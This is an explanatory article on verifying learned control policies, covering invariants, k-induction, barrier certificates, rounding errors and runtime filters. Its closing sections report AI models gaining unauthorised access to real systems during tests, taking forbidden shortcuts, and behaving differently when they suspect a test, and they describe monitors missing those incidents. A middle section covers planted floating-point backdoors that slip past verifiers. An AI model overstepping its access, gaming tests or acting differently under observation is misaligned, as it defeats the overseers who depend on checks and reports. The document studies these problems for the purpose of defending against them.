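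For some of these policies, the researchers should find every failure. They could do this in models small enough for a verifier to finish without a step limit, or for the policy to be run from every start on a fine grid. Mazouni and Gotlieb's map of Lunar Lander came close. Recording the step at which each of its roughly 20,000 failing runs crashed would show the depth of nearly every failure for one policy. But a landing ends within a limited time, so the collection also needs tasks that can continue indefinitely, such as walking or keeping a tank at a safe level.

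For each failure, the researchers should record how many steps it took to reach the fault and how many to reach the failure, how often the failure occurs from ordinary starts, and how much harm it would do. They should also report the length of every clean run, because leaving out runs that ended before a failure could occur would make failures look shallower than they are.

The most informative figure would be the chance of failure at each step among runs that have not yet failed. If this chance is 1 in 100,000 at every step, about 0.2 per cent of runs fail within 200 steps and 63 per cent fail within 100,000, so a 200-step search would find few of the failures. If the chance instead fell to almost nothing after 50 steps and stayed there in runs a hundred times longer than the training episodes, a short check would be good evidence of safety for policies of that kind. If it rose just after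 the length of the training episodes, a check that stopped at that length would miss the steps where failure becomes more likely.

The researchers should then repeat the measurements with larger networks and harder tasks. In Pérez-Acle's programs, the horizon needed to catch 99 per cent of failures grew roughly in line with program length. If it grows similarly for policies, engineers could use the trend to choose a horizon for a new policy. If it varies unpredictably between policies, the depth of past bugs will be little help in deciding when to stop a search.

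## Extending a finite check to a proof for unlimited time

If a finite check can rule out failures after any number of steps, engineers do not need to guess how long a policy might run before a bug appears. Suppose a second policy controls the 100-unit tank. It drains the tank to 50 when the level is between 60 and 61, and otherwise adds 0.1 per step. The tank starts at 50, reaches 60 at step 100 and returns to 50 at step 101. Because nothing is random and the policy's action depends only on the level, the tank will repeat the same 101 steps for as long as it runs.

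A 200-step simulation can therefore prove that this policy never overflows the tank, although a simulation of the same length missed the first policy's overflow at step 501. But the check has to detect the repetition. A check that only compares each level with 100 passes both policies and gives no reason to trust one more than the other.

### Visiting every reachable state

If a system has several starting states or involves chance, a repeated state in one run does not prove safety, because other runs may reach different states. The search has to follow every possible next state, store each new one, and continue until it finds no new ones. Suppose the inflow to the tank is either 0.1 or 0.2 at each step. There are infinitely many possible runs, but the level is always one of 102 values, from 50.0 to 60.1 in tenths. If the search stores all 102 without finding an overflow, it has proved that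 the policy is safe for unlimited time.

The search does not need to store states if the engineer knows a *completeness threshold*, a number of steps such that if no failure is possible within it, none is possible at any depth. One such threshold is the distance to the farthest reachable state, counted in steps along the shortest route from a start, because every reachable state, including any failure, can be reached within that many steps. For the second policy with a steady inflow of 0.1, this distance is 100.

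An engineer who cannot calculate that distance can use the total number of possible states instead, because a shortest route never visits the same state twice. For the tank this is 1,001 steps, ten times more than necessary. For most systems this number is far too large to check. Finding the exact distance is often about as hard as the original problem, because it requires showing that no new state appears after a certain step. If the states are continuous, no method can calculate a threshold for every system, since that would solve an undecidable problem.

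### Proving safety with a single step

An *inductive invariant* makes long runs unnecessary. It is a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. It contains every starting state.
2. It contains no failure.
3. From any state in the set, every possible next state is also in the set.

Let R(s) mean that s is in the set, and let I, T and F describe starting states, steps and failures, as they did for bounded model checking. The conditions are then

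I(s) ⇒ R(s), R(s) ⇒ ¬F(s), and R(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ R(s′).

Every run starts in the set and no step can take a run out of it, so no run ever reaches a failure. The third condition covers only one step, but it applies again after every step.

For the second tank policy, the obvious set to try, every level up to 100, is not inductive. It contains 50 and no overflow, but the policy adds 0.1 to a level of 100, which takes the tank out of the set. If the tank started at 70, it would overflow at step 301. The tank never reaches such high levels from 50, but the third condition still covers them because it applies to every state in the set.

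The levels from 50 to just below 60.1 form an inductive invariant. A level from 50 to just below 60 rises by 0.1 and stays below 60.1. A level from 60 to just below 60.1 drains to 50. These two cases cover the whole range, so a one-step check proves the policy safe forever from any starting level in the range. A range that ended at 60 would not work, because 59.95 would rise to 60.05.

The first policy has no inductive invariant. It eventually takes the tank from 50 to 100.1, so any set that contains 50 and that the policy never leaves must also contain 100.1, which is an overflow. The same argument shows that no unsafe policy has an inductive invariant, so finding one proves that a policy is safe.

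### Looking at several steps at once

It can be hard to think of a suitable set. With *k-induction*, an engineer can keep the original property, "at most 100", and examine k consecutive states instead of one. The rule has two parts:

1. **Base case:** the first k states of every run are safe.
2. **Step case:** whenever k consecutive states are safe, the next state is safe too.

Every state of every run is safe if the first k states of each run are safe and any k consecutive safe states are always followed by another safe state. The first k states guarantee that the next one is safe, and the same argument then applies to each later state. With k = 1, this is ordinary induction. A solver can check the second condition, called the step case, using almost the same constraints as for bounded model checking. The engineer drops the requirement that the run begins at a starting state and uses the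 solver to look for k safe states followed by a failure.

For the second tank policy, one such sequence rises through 390 safe levels, from 61.1 to 100.0 in steps of 0.1, and then overflows at 100.1. No sequence with more safe levels ends in an overflow, because the tank could reach 61.1 only by rising from 61.0, where the policy drains it. It therefore takes 391 safe states in a row to rule out an overflow at the next step, so the smallest k that works is 391. The invariant from 50 to just below 60.1 needed only one step.

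The rule correctly rejects the first policy. That policy's longest sequence of safe levels runs from 0 to 100, so the step case holds only when k is at least 1,002, and with k that large the base case finds the overflow at step 501.

Sometimes no k is large enough. If the inflow could be zero on some steps, a tank at 100 could stay there for any number of steps and then overflow, so no number of consecutive safe states would rule out a failure. A common remedy is to require all the states in the window to be different, which guarantees that some k works for any safe system with finitely many states. The engineer can also strengthen the property by replacing the limit of 100 with 61, which reduces k to 1 for the second policy because "at most 61" is inductive.

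### Growing a set until it stops

Guessing an invariant for a neural network is much harder than for the tank, so tools try to calculate one. They begin with the starting states, add every state the system could reach in one step, and repeat. If a step adds no new states and the set contains no failure states, the set is an invariant.

*Verifying reinforcement learning up to infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) introduced the first method for proving that neural networks controlling moving systems are safe for unlimited time. The method encloses the reachable states in simple shapes, which may also include states the system cannot reach. The choice of shape can decide whether the proof succeeds.

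One of their problems is a cruise controller that speeds up or slows down a car following another, which drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The controller fails if the gap between them falls to zero or less. The simplest shapes are rectangles, which store a separate range for each variable. Suppose the front car could be anywhere from 90 to 130 metres along the road, and the controlled car anywhere from 70 to 110. The rectangle then includes a case where the front car is at 90 and the controlled car is at 110, even if this can never happen, so the tool cannot rule out a crash.

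Octagons also store sums and differences of variables, including the gap between the cars, which removes the false crash. But they still store the cars' positions on the road, which increase forever, so the set never stops growing. The team therefore designed a shape that records the gap, the speeds and the controlled car's acceleration, but not the positions. With this shape, the set stopped growing and contained no crash.

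The networks had two hidden layers, with 32 units each for a bouncing ball and 64 each for the other tasks. Each proof had a limit of 300 seconds. The averages in the table cover only the successful proofs.

| Task | State variables | Policies proved safe | Steps until the set stopped growing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing (rectangles) | 2 | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Cruise control, exact sensors | 6 | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
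| Cruise control, sensor errors up to 0.05 | 6 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Pole on a cart, steps of 0.001 s | 4 | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Pole on a cart, steps of 0.02 s | 4 | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

With exact sensors, the set for cruise control stopped growing after an average of 467 steps, less than half the length of a training episode. The proof then covered runs of any length, which addresses the worry that a policy may fail when it runs for longer than its training episodes.

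The method cannot show that a policy is unsafe. If the enclosing set touches a failure, the result is "inconclusive", and the set may also keep growing until time runs out. When the sensors had errors, Bacci and colleagues could prove five cruise controllers safe. They write that only a few stayed safe, but the other 17 may have been safe too. The proofs for the pole cover only its angle, because the team let the cart move any distance.

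### Searching from both ends

Hosseini and colleagues looked for invariants for policies with memory. The memory affects future actions, so the invariant has to include its contents as well as the state of the environment.

Their tool runs two searches together. The first grows a set from the starting states, as Bacci and colleagues do. The second begins with every state in the model and calculates where the system could be after one step, two steps and so on. If every state still possible after some number of steps is safe, and the earlier steps are safe from the real starting states, the policy is safe forever. The second search suits policies that recover from almost any situation. It would fail for the second tank policy, which overflows from 70, but the first search, starting from 50, would succeed at step 101.

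The team tested three networks that balance a pole on a cart. The pole had to stay within a given angle, and the cart within one unit of the centre, forever. The searches went up to nine steps deep and had a limit of 10,000 seconds. For a network with two memory layers of 16 units, the tool found an invariant for each of the four angles in 5 to 12 seconds. A network with one layer of 16 units failed every requirement, and the tool showed this in under three seconds each time.

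Three of the four proofs came from the search that begins with every state, and each finished after one step. This is surprising, because the paper lets the cart's position range up to 4.8 units either side of the centre, and a cart four units from the centre cannot get within one unit of it in one step. The search presumably began from a smaller region, but the paper does not describe one.

Hosseini and colleagues search for repeating runs, as whiRL does, and call them *lassos*. The tank has only one run, so completing a lasso at step 101 proves it safe. In an environment with chance, a lasso shows only that one run can repeat forever, and another may fail. The team therefore uses lassos to disprove requirements that something must eventually happen. In a test of whether a pendulum eventually swings upright, the search reached its time limit on three of four requirements for a network with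 two layers of ten units.

### Working back from the failure

A tool can also begin with the failure states and work backwards. For the second tank policy, safe levels above 99.9 overflow on the next step, levels above 99.8 overflow within two steps, and so on. After 390 steps, the set of levels that lead to an overflow reaches down to just above 61 and stops growing, because no level outside it leads into it. The starting level of 50 is not in the set, so the policy is safe. The step count matches the k-induction result because both methods have to cover the longest route through safe levels to an overflow.

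Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine forward and backward analysis. Their tool calculates forward sets, which contain the states the system could reach over a number of steps, and backward sets, which contain the states that could lead to a failure within a few more. If the forward sets contain no failure and the last one does not overlap the backward sets, the policy is safe for the total number of steps. The tool does not continue until either set stops growing, so it proves safety only for that number of steps.

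Over a horizon of 50 steps, combined forward and backward analysis took four to seven minutes to show that a simple car with four state variables avoided failure, while forward analysis alone took 19 to 49 minutes. For an aircraft with six state variables, the combined method took about an hour to cover ten steps, compared with roughly two hours for forward analysis alone. On an easier problem with a cart, the extra backward analysis made the check slower. Calculating each step faster helps, but a proof for unlimited time also needs a set that stops growing, and none of these runs tested for that.

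### Grouping states with yes-or-no questions

*Predicate abstraction* replaces a large or infinite set of states with a small number of groups. A verification tool chooses yes-or-no questions, called predicates, and groups states that have the same answers. It draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy can take at least one state in the first to a state in the second. If no path of arrows leads from a group containing a starting state to a group containing a failure, the policy is safe for runs of any length.

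The single question "is the level above 100?" divides the tank's states into two groups, safe and overflow. An arrow leads from the safe group to the overflow group because a level of 100 is followed by 100.1. No real run from 50 takes that path, so the tool has to *refine* the groups by adding a question. If it adds "is the level from 50 to just below 60.1?", the group containing the starting level has an arrow only to itself, and the proof is complete.

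The choice of question matters here too. A tool might add "is the level above 99.9?", find that levels just below 99.9 lead into the new group, add "is the level above 99.8?", and continue down to 61. The proof would then need 390 extra questions, although one well-chosen question would be enough.

Jain and colleagues applied this method to policies made of 5 to 30 decision trees that imitate neural networks. Each check was limited to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. They proved some tree policies safe within seconds, while checks of the corresponding networks ran out of time. Most of the tree policies also performed about as well as the networks, which makes them the better choice when a proof matters. But a proof about the trees does not apply to the network they imitate. In one case, the network would drive a robot into a wall, while its imitations were safe because they happened to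 turn at the last moment.

The robot, a TurtleBot, senses the distance to obstacles and can turn left, turn right or move forward. Earlier work had checked only whether the policy would drive into a wall directly in front of it. Jain and colleagues checked whether the robot would ever hit a wall that was initially several steps away. For the safe neural policy, the check took about the same time however far away the wall was, because the method found a simple reason for safety that did not depend on the distance. nuXmv, a general-purpose verifier, ran out of time or memory on every TurtleBot policy under every setting the team tried, including k-induction.

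### Learning a certificate

A *barrier certificate* describes an invariant with a function B that gives every state a number. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, state three conditions for systems that change continuously:

- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x;
- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x;
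- B is falling wherever B(x) = 0.

If the state has n variables and variable i changes at rate fᵢ(x), the third condition is

Σ (∂B/∂xᵢ) · fᵢ(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0,

where the sum runs from i = 1 to n. The system cannot cross from negative to positive values, because B is falling at the boundary.

For example, suppose a controller changes the level x of a tank at a rate of 55 − x per second. The level starts at 60 or below, and the tank overflows above 100. The function B(x) = x − 70 is at most −10 at the start and above 30 when the tank overflows. At the boundary, x = 70, the level falls at 15 per second, so it never rises past 70.

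For more complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network to act as B. Training normally adjusts the network until it meets the conditions at many sample points, but the certificate requires them to hold at every state in a region, and they may fail between the samples.

For the first tank policy, which adds 0.1 at every step, "at most 100" is a false certificate, but only levels above 99.9 break the third condition for an invariant. A program that tests the condition at 100 random levels between 0 and 100 has about a 90 per cent chance of missing all of them and accepting the certificate, even though the tank overflows at step 501. With 1,000 random levels, the chance is still 37 per cent. Testing a certificate at a finite number of levels can therefore miss a failure, just as testing a policy can.

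### Checking the whole region

Kranzlmüller and colleagues build the proof into the training. They pass whole sets of states through the network, rather than single points, and calculate bounds on its output. The training penalises the worst value within those bounds, so a penalty of zero proves that all three conditions hold everywhere. The third condition is the most difficult because the boundary moves each time the network changes. The program finds the boundary again by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding pieces that cannot contain a zero.

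The team solved 13 problems with 2 to 9 state variables, using ten random starting networks for each. Average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. The slowest problem had only two variables, and the one with nine took about a second, so the form of the equations mattered more than the number of variables. None of the 13 problems includes a learned policy, so the results don't show how well the method would find certificates for a system with a neural controller.

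Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check certificates that other programs have trained. Their tool divides the state space into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and calculates simple upper and lower limits on the certificate's value and slope in each piece. These limits may prove that the conditions hold throughout a piece or show that they fail there. If they do neither, the tool cuts the piece in two and tries again.

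The new tool proved six certificates correct, for systems with two to four state variables. Checking the largest network, which had three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds. A much smaller network, with two layers of 64 units, took 36 minutes because the tool had to examine about three million pieces. An older solver, dReal, took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two certificates that the new tool checked in under six seconds, and it timed out on two others.

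These certificates show that at every state in the region, some available action keeps the system inside, but a particular policy may choose a different action. In Schmalz and Jain's terms, V(π, s) may then be 1 even though V\*(s) = 0. To cover the policy as well, an engineer has to check the action it chooses or add a filter that replaces any action that would leave the region.

### When the search for a proof fails

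If a tool finds no invariant or certificate, the policy may still be safe. An invariant may exist that the tool's shapes cannot describe, as happened with octagons for cruise control. The tool may also run out of time, as Cascioli and colleagues' verifier did on many policies that were safe when started from every state they sampled.

For the network with one layer of 32 units, Hosseini and colleagues' tool took 41 seconds to prove that the pole always stays within 4.5 degrees. A pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 6 and within 18, yet the tool reached its 10,000-second limit on both of these easier requirements.

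Kranzlmüller and colleagues similarly found that the simplest network they tried as a certificate never worked for their slowest problem, although a more complex one proved the same system safe. For two other systems that are also safe, a rival tool, FOSSIL, found certificates from only seven and eight of its ten starting networks.

A failed search for a certificate can still be weak evidence that a policy is unsafe, because an unsafe policy never has a valid certificate. Suppose 90 of 100 policies are safe and a tool can prove half of the safe ones. The 55 unproved policies include all 10 unsafe ones, so about 18 per cent of them are unsafe, compared with 10 per cent of the original group. Most of the unproved policies are still safe, and the evidence from a failed search is weaker when the tool succeeds on fewer of the safe policies.

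A counterexample to a certificate may be a state that the policy never reaches, such as a level of 100 under the second tank policy, so it is not necessarily a violation.

### The size of policy these methods can handle

The cruise-control networks that Bacci and colleagues verified have roughly 4,500 weights each, while the driving policy that Kang and colleagues fuzzed has 1.5 million. Manganaris and colleagues describe methods based on discrete groups of states as the least scalable, reachability analysis as moderately scalable and certificates as the most scalable. They note that many current tools accept only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, which have no memory. Many recent robot policies use transformers, the type of network behind most language models, or diffusion models, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Work on verifying these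 policies has only begun.

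## What can differ between the check and deployment

A safety check may be a proof if the network is small, but for larger policies it will mostly be a set of tests. Both apply to a model, which consists of a description of the environment, a set of starting states, a failure condition and one particular copy of the policy. If any of these differs in deployment, the result may no longer apply.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write the property that a verifier tries to prove about a network f as

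x ∈ D_in ⇒ f(x) ∈ D_out.

The property to be proved is that if the input x is in one chosen set, the network's output is in another. When x is outside the first set, the property holds whatever the network does, so proving it gives no information about how the network behaves on that input.

### A proved policy in a different tank

The second policy for the 100-unit tank drains it to 50 when the level is between 60 and 61, and otherwise adds 0.1 per step. Starting from 50, the tank provably never overflows, but the proof depends on the inflow being 0.1. If a larger pipe raises the real inflow to 1.4 per step, the level goes from 59.8 at step 7 to 61.2 at step 8. This skips the range where the policy drains the tank, so the tank overflows at step 36.

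Smaller errors do no harm here. If the inflow is between 0 and 1, the level cannot jump across the draining range. An engineer can prove this with the levels from 50 to 61 as the invariant. A proof for a range of inflows is more useful than one for a single value, as long as the real inflow is in the range.

A disturbance can cause a failure even when the inflow is right. If somebody tips in a bucket of 2 units when the level is 59.5, the next level is 61.6. The policy keeps adding 0.1 per step, and the tank overflows 385 steps later. The engineer could have included this disturbance in the model, but only if they had anticipated it.

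Deployment can also begin from a state outside the checked set, and the same policy overflows when it starts from 70. CORA's proof for the pole on a cart used only 40 per cent of the starting range for each of the four state variables, which is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, of the original starting region.

The kind of sensor error matters more than its size. A sensor that always reads 1.5 units too low is harmless, because the policy still drains the tank when the reading reaches 60, at a true level of 61.5. But if the sensor sticks at a correct reading of 55, the policy keeps filling the tank, which overflows 451 steps later. Engineers can include sensor errors in the model, but this makes proofs harder to find, as Bacci and colleagues discovered with cruise control.

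*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone crash from 2020. The drone's GPS and compass signals became unreliable, and it automatically switched from holding its position to a more basic flight mode. The pilot did not notice the switch at first and lost control.

### Harms that the check did not look for

A policy can also avoid every state in the failure condition and still do harm. Chambers and colleagues note that earlier researchers judged simulated drone flights by simple rules, such as whether the drone finished its mission on time and stayed close to the planned path. If the pilot takes over in mid-flight, the drone should leave its mission and hover, but a drone that ignores the pilot and finishes the mission on time and near the planned path would still pass these rules.

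Chambers and colleagues therefore wrote a decision tree that checks whether the drone did what the takeover required. It also marks a run as invalid if the situation under test never arose, so the run doesn't count as a pass.

Other harms need more time than the check allowed. Manino and colleagues mention soldiers who died because of a faulty air-defence missile. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery's clock counted tenths of a second, and its computer stored 0.1 as a number about 0.000000095 too small. After 8 hours the clock was wrong by 0.03 seconds, so the system would probably have passed an eight-hour test. But the battery had been running for about 100 hours, and the error had grown to 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel more than 500 metres. This software was written by hand, but a learned policy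 using the same clock would have had the same problem.

### The verified network and the network that runs

Rounding affects neural networks too. Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a fixed number of binary digits, usually 32, and rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0, because 16,777,217 rounds to 16,777,216, while 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer of 1. The order of operations also matters, since subtracting before adding gives 1 in both cases.

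A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many inputs it handles at once. ONNX, a widely used file format for neural networks, does not fix this order, so the same file can produce different outputs on different machines.

Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. Some networks use the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), which never falls as x rises. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

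Errors this small do not matter if the proof leaves a margin larger than all the rounding combined. But Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the difference between the two networks can be as large as an attacker wants. They planted a small switch in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The switch calculates a sum like the one above and changes the network's answers if the result is unusual. One version was right on 98.11 per cent of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit. Another version responded to the order of addition. On one graphics processor, it was right on 0.11 per cent of images when it handled them one at a time and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten.

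The team then gave the altered networks to ten set-ups of well-known verifiers, and tried the three order-based switches in eight computing environments.

| Planted switch | Environments where it changed the answers | Verifier set-ups that always detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The precision it was built for | 0 of 10 |
| Order 1 | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

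The third order-based switch adds 512 ones, then adds a very large number and subtracts it. In that order the result is 512. If the large number is added before the ones, rounding discards each 1 and the result is 0. The verifiers computed bounds on the sum that excluded 0, so they missed what the network would do in an environment that added the numbers in a different order.

Training is very unlikely to produce such a switch by accident. The main danger is that a dishonest supplier could use one to get a harmful network through verification. For ordinary networks, rounding seems to matter less often. Manino and colleagues took 208 problems in which verifiers had found a violation by treating the network's arithmetic as exact, translated them into runnable C code, and reproduced a violation in 206. This suggests that violations usually survive rounding, but there is no matching figure for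 proofs, and the team cites earlier work in which rounding differences were large enough to invalidate many proofs.

One remedy is to verify the code itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs, with 15 minutes for each program. On average, a verifier answered about 11 per cent of them correctly and about 3 per cent incorrectly, and gave no answer on the rest. CBMC gave the most answers, 492, but 121 of these were false alarms. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of reporting ten unsafe programs as safe. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 programs that contained learned control policies, and the other seven verifiers solved none.

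Szász and colleagues suggest instead that if the computing environment always works in the same way, a verifier can cover what it does by following its exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. To get such a proof, an engineer has to choose the processor, software library and batch size before the check, and repeat the check if any of them changes.

### Changing the policy after the check

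Developers often *compress* a network by storing its weights with fewer digits, so that it runs faster or on a cheaper chip. This produces much larger rounding errors. Suppose the tank policy starts to drain when 0.26 times the level reaches 15.6, which happens at a level of 60, and stops draining above 61. If compression rounds 0.26 to 0.25, the level needed to start draining rises to 62.4. Since this is above 61, the policy never drains the tank, and it overflows at step 501.

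Retraining can change any of a policy's decisions, including ones the developers did not mean to change. A proof about the old policy does not cover the new one, but if the developers kept the invariant from that proof, a one-step check may be enough to prove the new policy safe too.

Replacing a whole controller can also alter the system around it. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compared eight industrial control systems, each built once with a conventional controller and once with a learned one. On average, the learned versions had 25.7 per cent more core components and 20.5 per cent more connections between them. Checks on the conventional version would not have covered those additions.

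### Language models that may recognise a test

A language model that acts as an agent, for example by browsing websites and running programs, is also a policy. Its environment includes anything a person might type or a website might contain, so nobody can list all the possible next states. Developers test the model in artificial environments and have to judge how well these resemble real use.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. In July, Anthropic had said of the first three incidents that the models appeared to mistake the real internet for part of a simulation. It now thinks that their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable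 evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts also missed the fourth incident, which came to light in August.

Anthropic's earlier tests had given no warning of misconduct this serious. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. It has since built simulated versions, and in one of them Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real one. It calls designing tests that represent real use an open research problem. In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1,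 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

By November the models were more alert to tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 stated a suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model may also suspect a test without stating it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a measurement from Anthropic's system card, based on the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and this seemed to affect a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema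 objects that the card gives little information about whether the suspicion makes behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. One of them, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task.

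If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the runs in which it recognises one are poor evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in those. Then only about 1,000 of 10,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. For that behaviour, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3 failures in 1,000 runs, ten times the limit calculated from all 10,000. The true rate could be higher still, because the scenarios most likely to provoke misconduct may also look the most artificial. A test can also exaggerate the danger if a model takes risks because it thinks that nothing is real.

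### Acting during the run

Nobody can foresee every difference, so engineers also add protection that works during deployment. A *runtime monitor* raises an alarm or stops the run when it detects a problem. A *safety filter*, also called a shield, checks each action before the policy carries it out and replaces any it classifies as unsafe.

A filter that shuts the tank's valve whenever the level is above 99 does not need to predict the bucket of water. It measures the higher level afterwards and has hundreds of steps in which to act. It also makes the first tank policy safe, although the 200-step check missed that policy's overflow. As long as the inflow is never more than 1, the filter's guarantee holds for every possible policy, including one that has been retrained or compressed.

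The filter fails if it reads the same stuck sensor as the policy. Monitors for language models can have a similar weakness. Anthropic tried several of its monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Another system, which blocks actions as they happen, would have stopped two of the three. The filters that screen cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three, but three cases are weak evidence. Even if they were a random sample, a filter that catches only 37 per cent of incidents would have a 5 per cent chance of catching all three.

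### How far ahead a filter has to look

Many filters use a model to look a limited number of steps ahead. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes an earlier method called *bounded prescience shielding*, which runs the simulator up to H steps forward from the current state. It picks an action that has at least one safe continuation of that length, if such an action exists. If none exists, the policy still meets the formal definition of "H-bounded safe", even though a failure is now unavoidable.

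Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second. It needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. A filter that looks 2 seconds ahead only checks that the car could avoid the wall for 2 seconds by braking. A braking car travels 30 metres in that time, so the filter lets the car keep its speed until it is 30 metres from the wall. The car then brakes as hard as it can and hits the wall at 10 metres per second.

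To guarantee safety for unlimited time, the filter should approve an action only if a plan exists that avoids failure and ends, within the lookahead, in a state where a simple fallback can keep the system safe forever. For the car, that state is standing still. If the filter finds no new plan at the next step, it carries out the rest of the old one, so it always has a safe plan. The car must start with such a plan, and if chance is involved, the plan must work for every outcome that the model allows. With a 2-second lookahead, this filter would never let the car go faster than 10 metres per second, so a short lookahead makes the car slow instead of unsafe.

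This guarantee again applies to a model of the environment, and a complicated environment may have no reliable model. He and colleagues train a neural network to predict the environment. Their filter uses it to sample a fixed number of predicted futures and replaces the policy's action if too many look unsafe. They acknowledge that this gives up the formal guarantee. An inaccurate network can label dangerous states as safe, and sampling can miss failures just as testing does. When the filter finds no safe action, it picks one at random.

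A fallback also needs to be checked. In the 2020 drone crash, the automatic switch to a simpler flight mode, meant to cope with bad signals, led to the loss of control. Chambers and colleagues tested another fallback, in which the pilot takes over during take-off and the drone should hold its position. When the simulated pilot took over within the first second, the test failed in all 20 runs. It failed in 65 per cent of runs when the takeover came between one and five seconds, and in none when it came between five and ten seconds, so a team that tried only late takeovers would have missed the problem.
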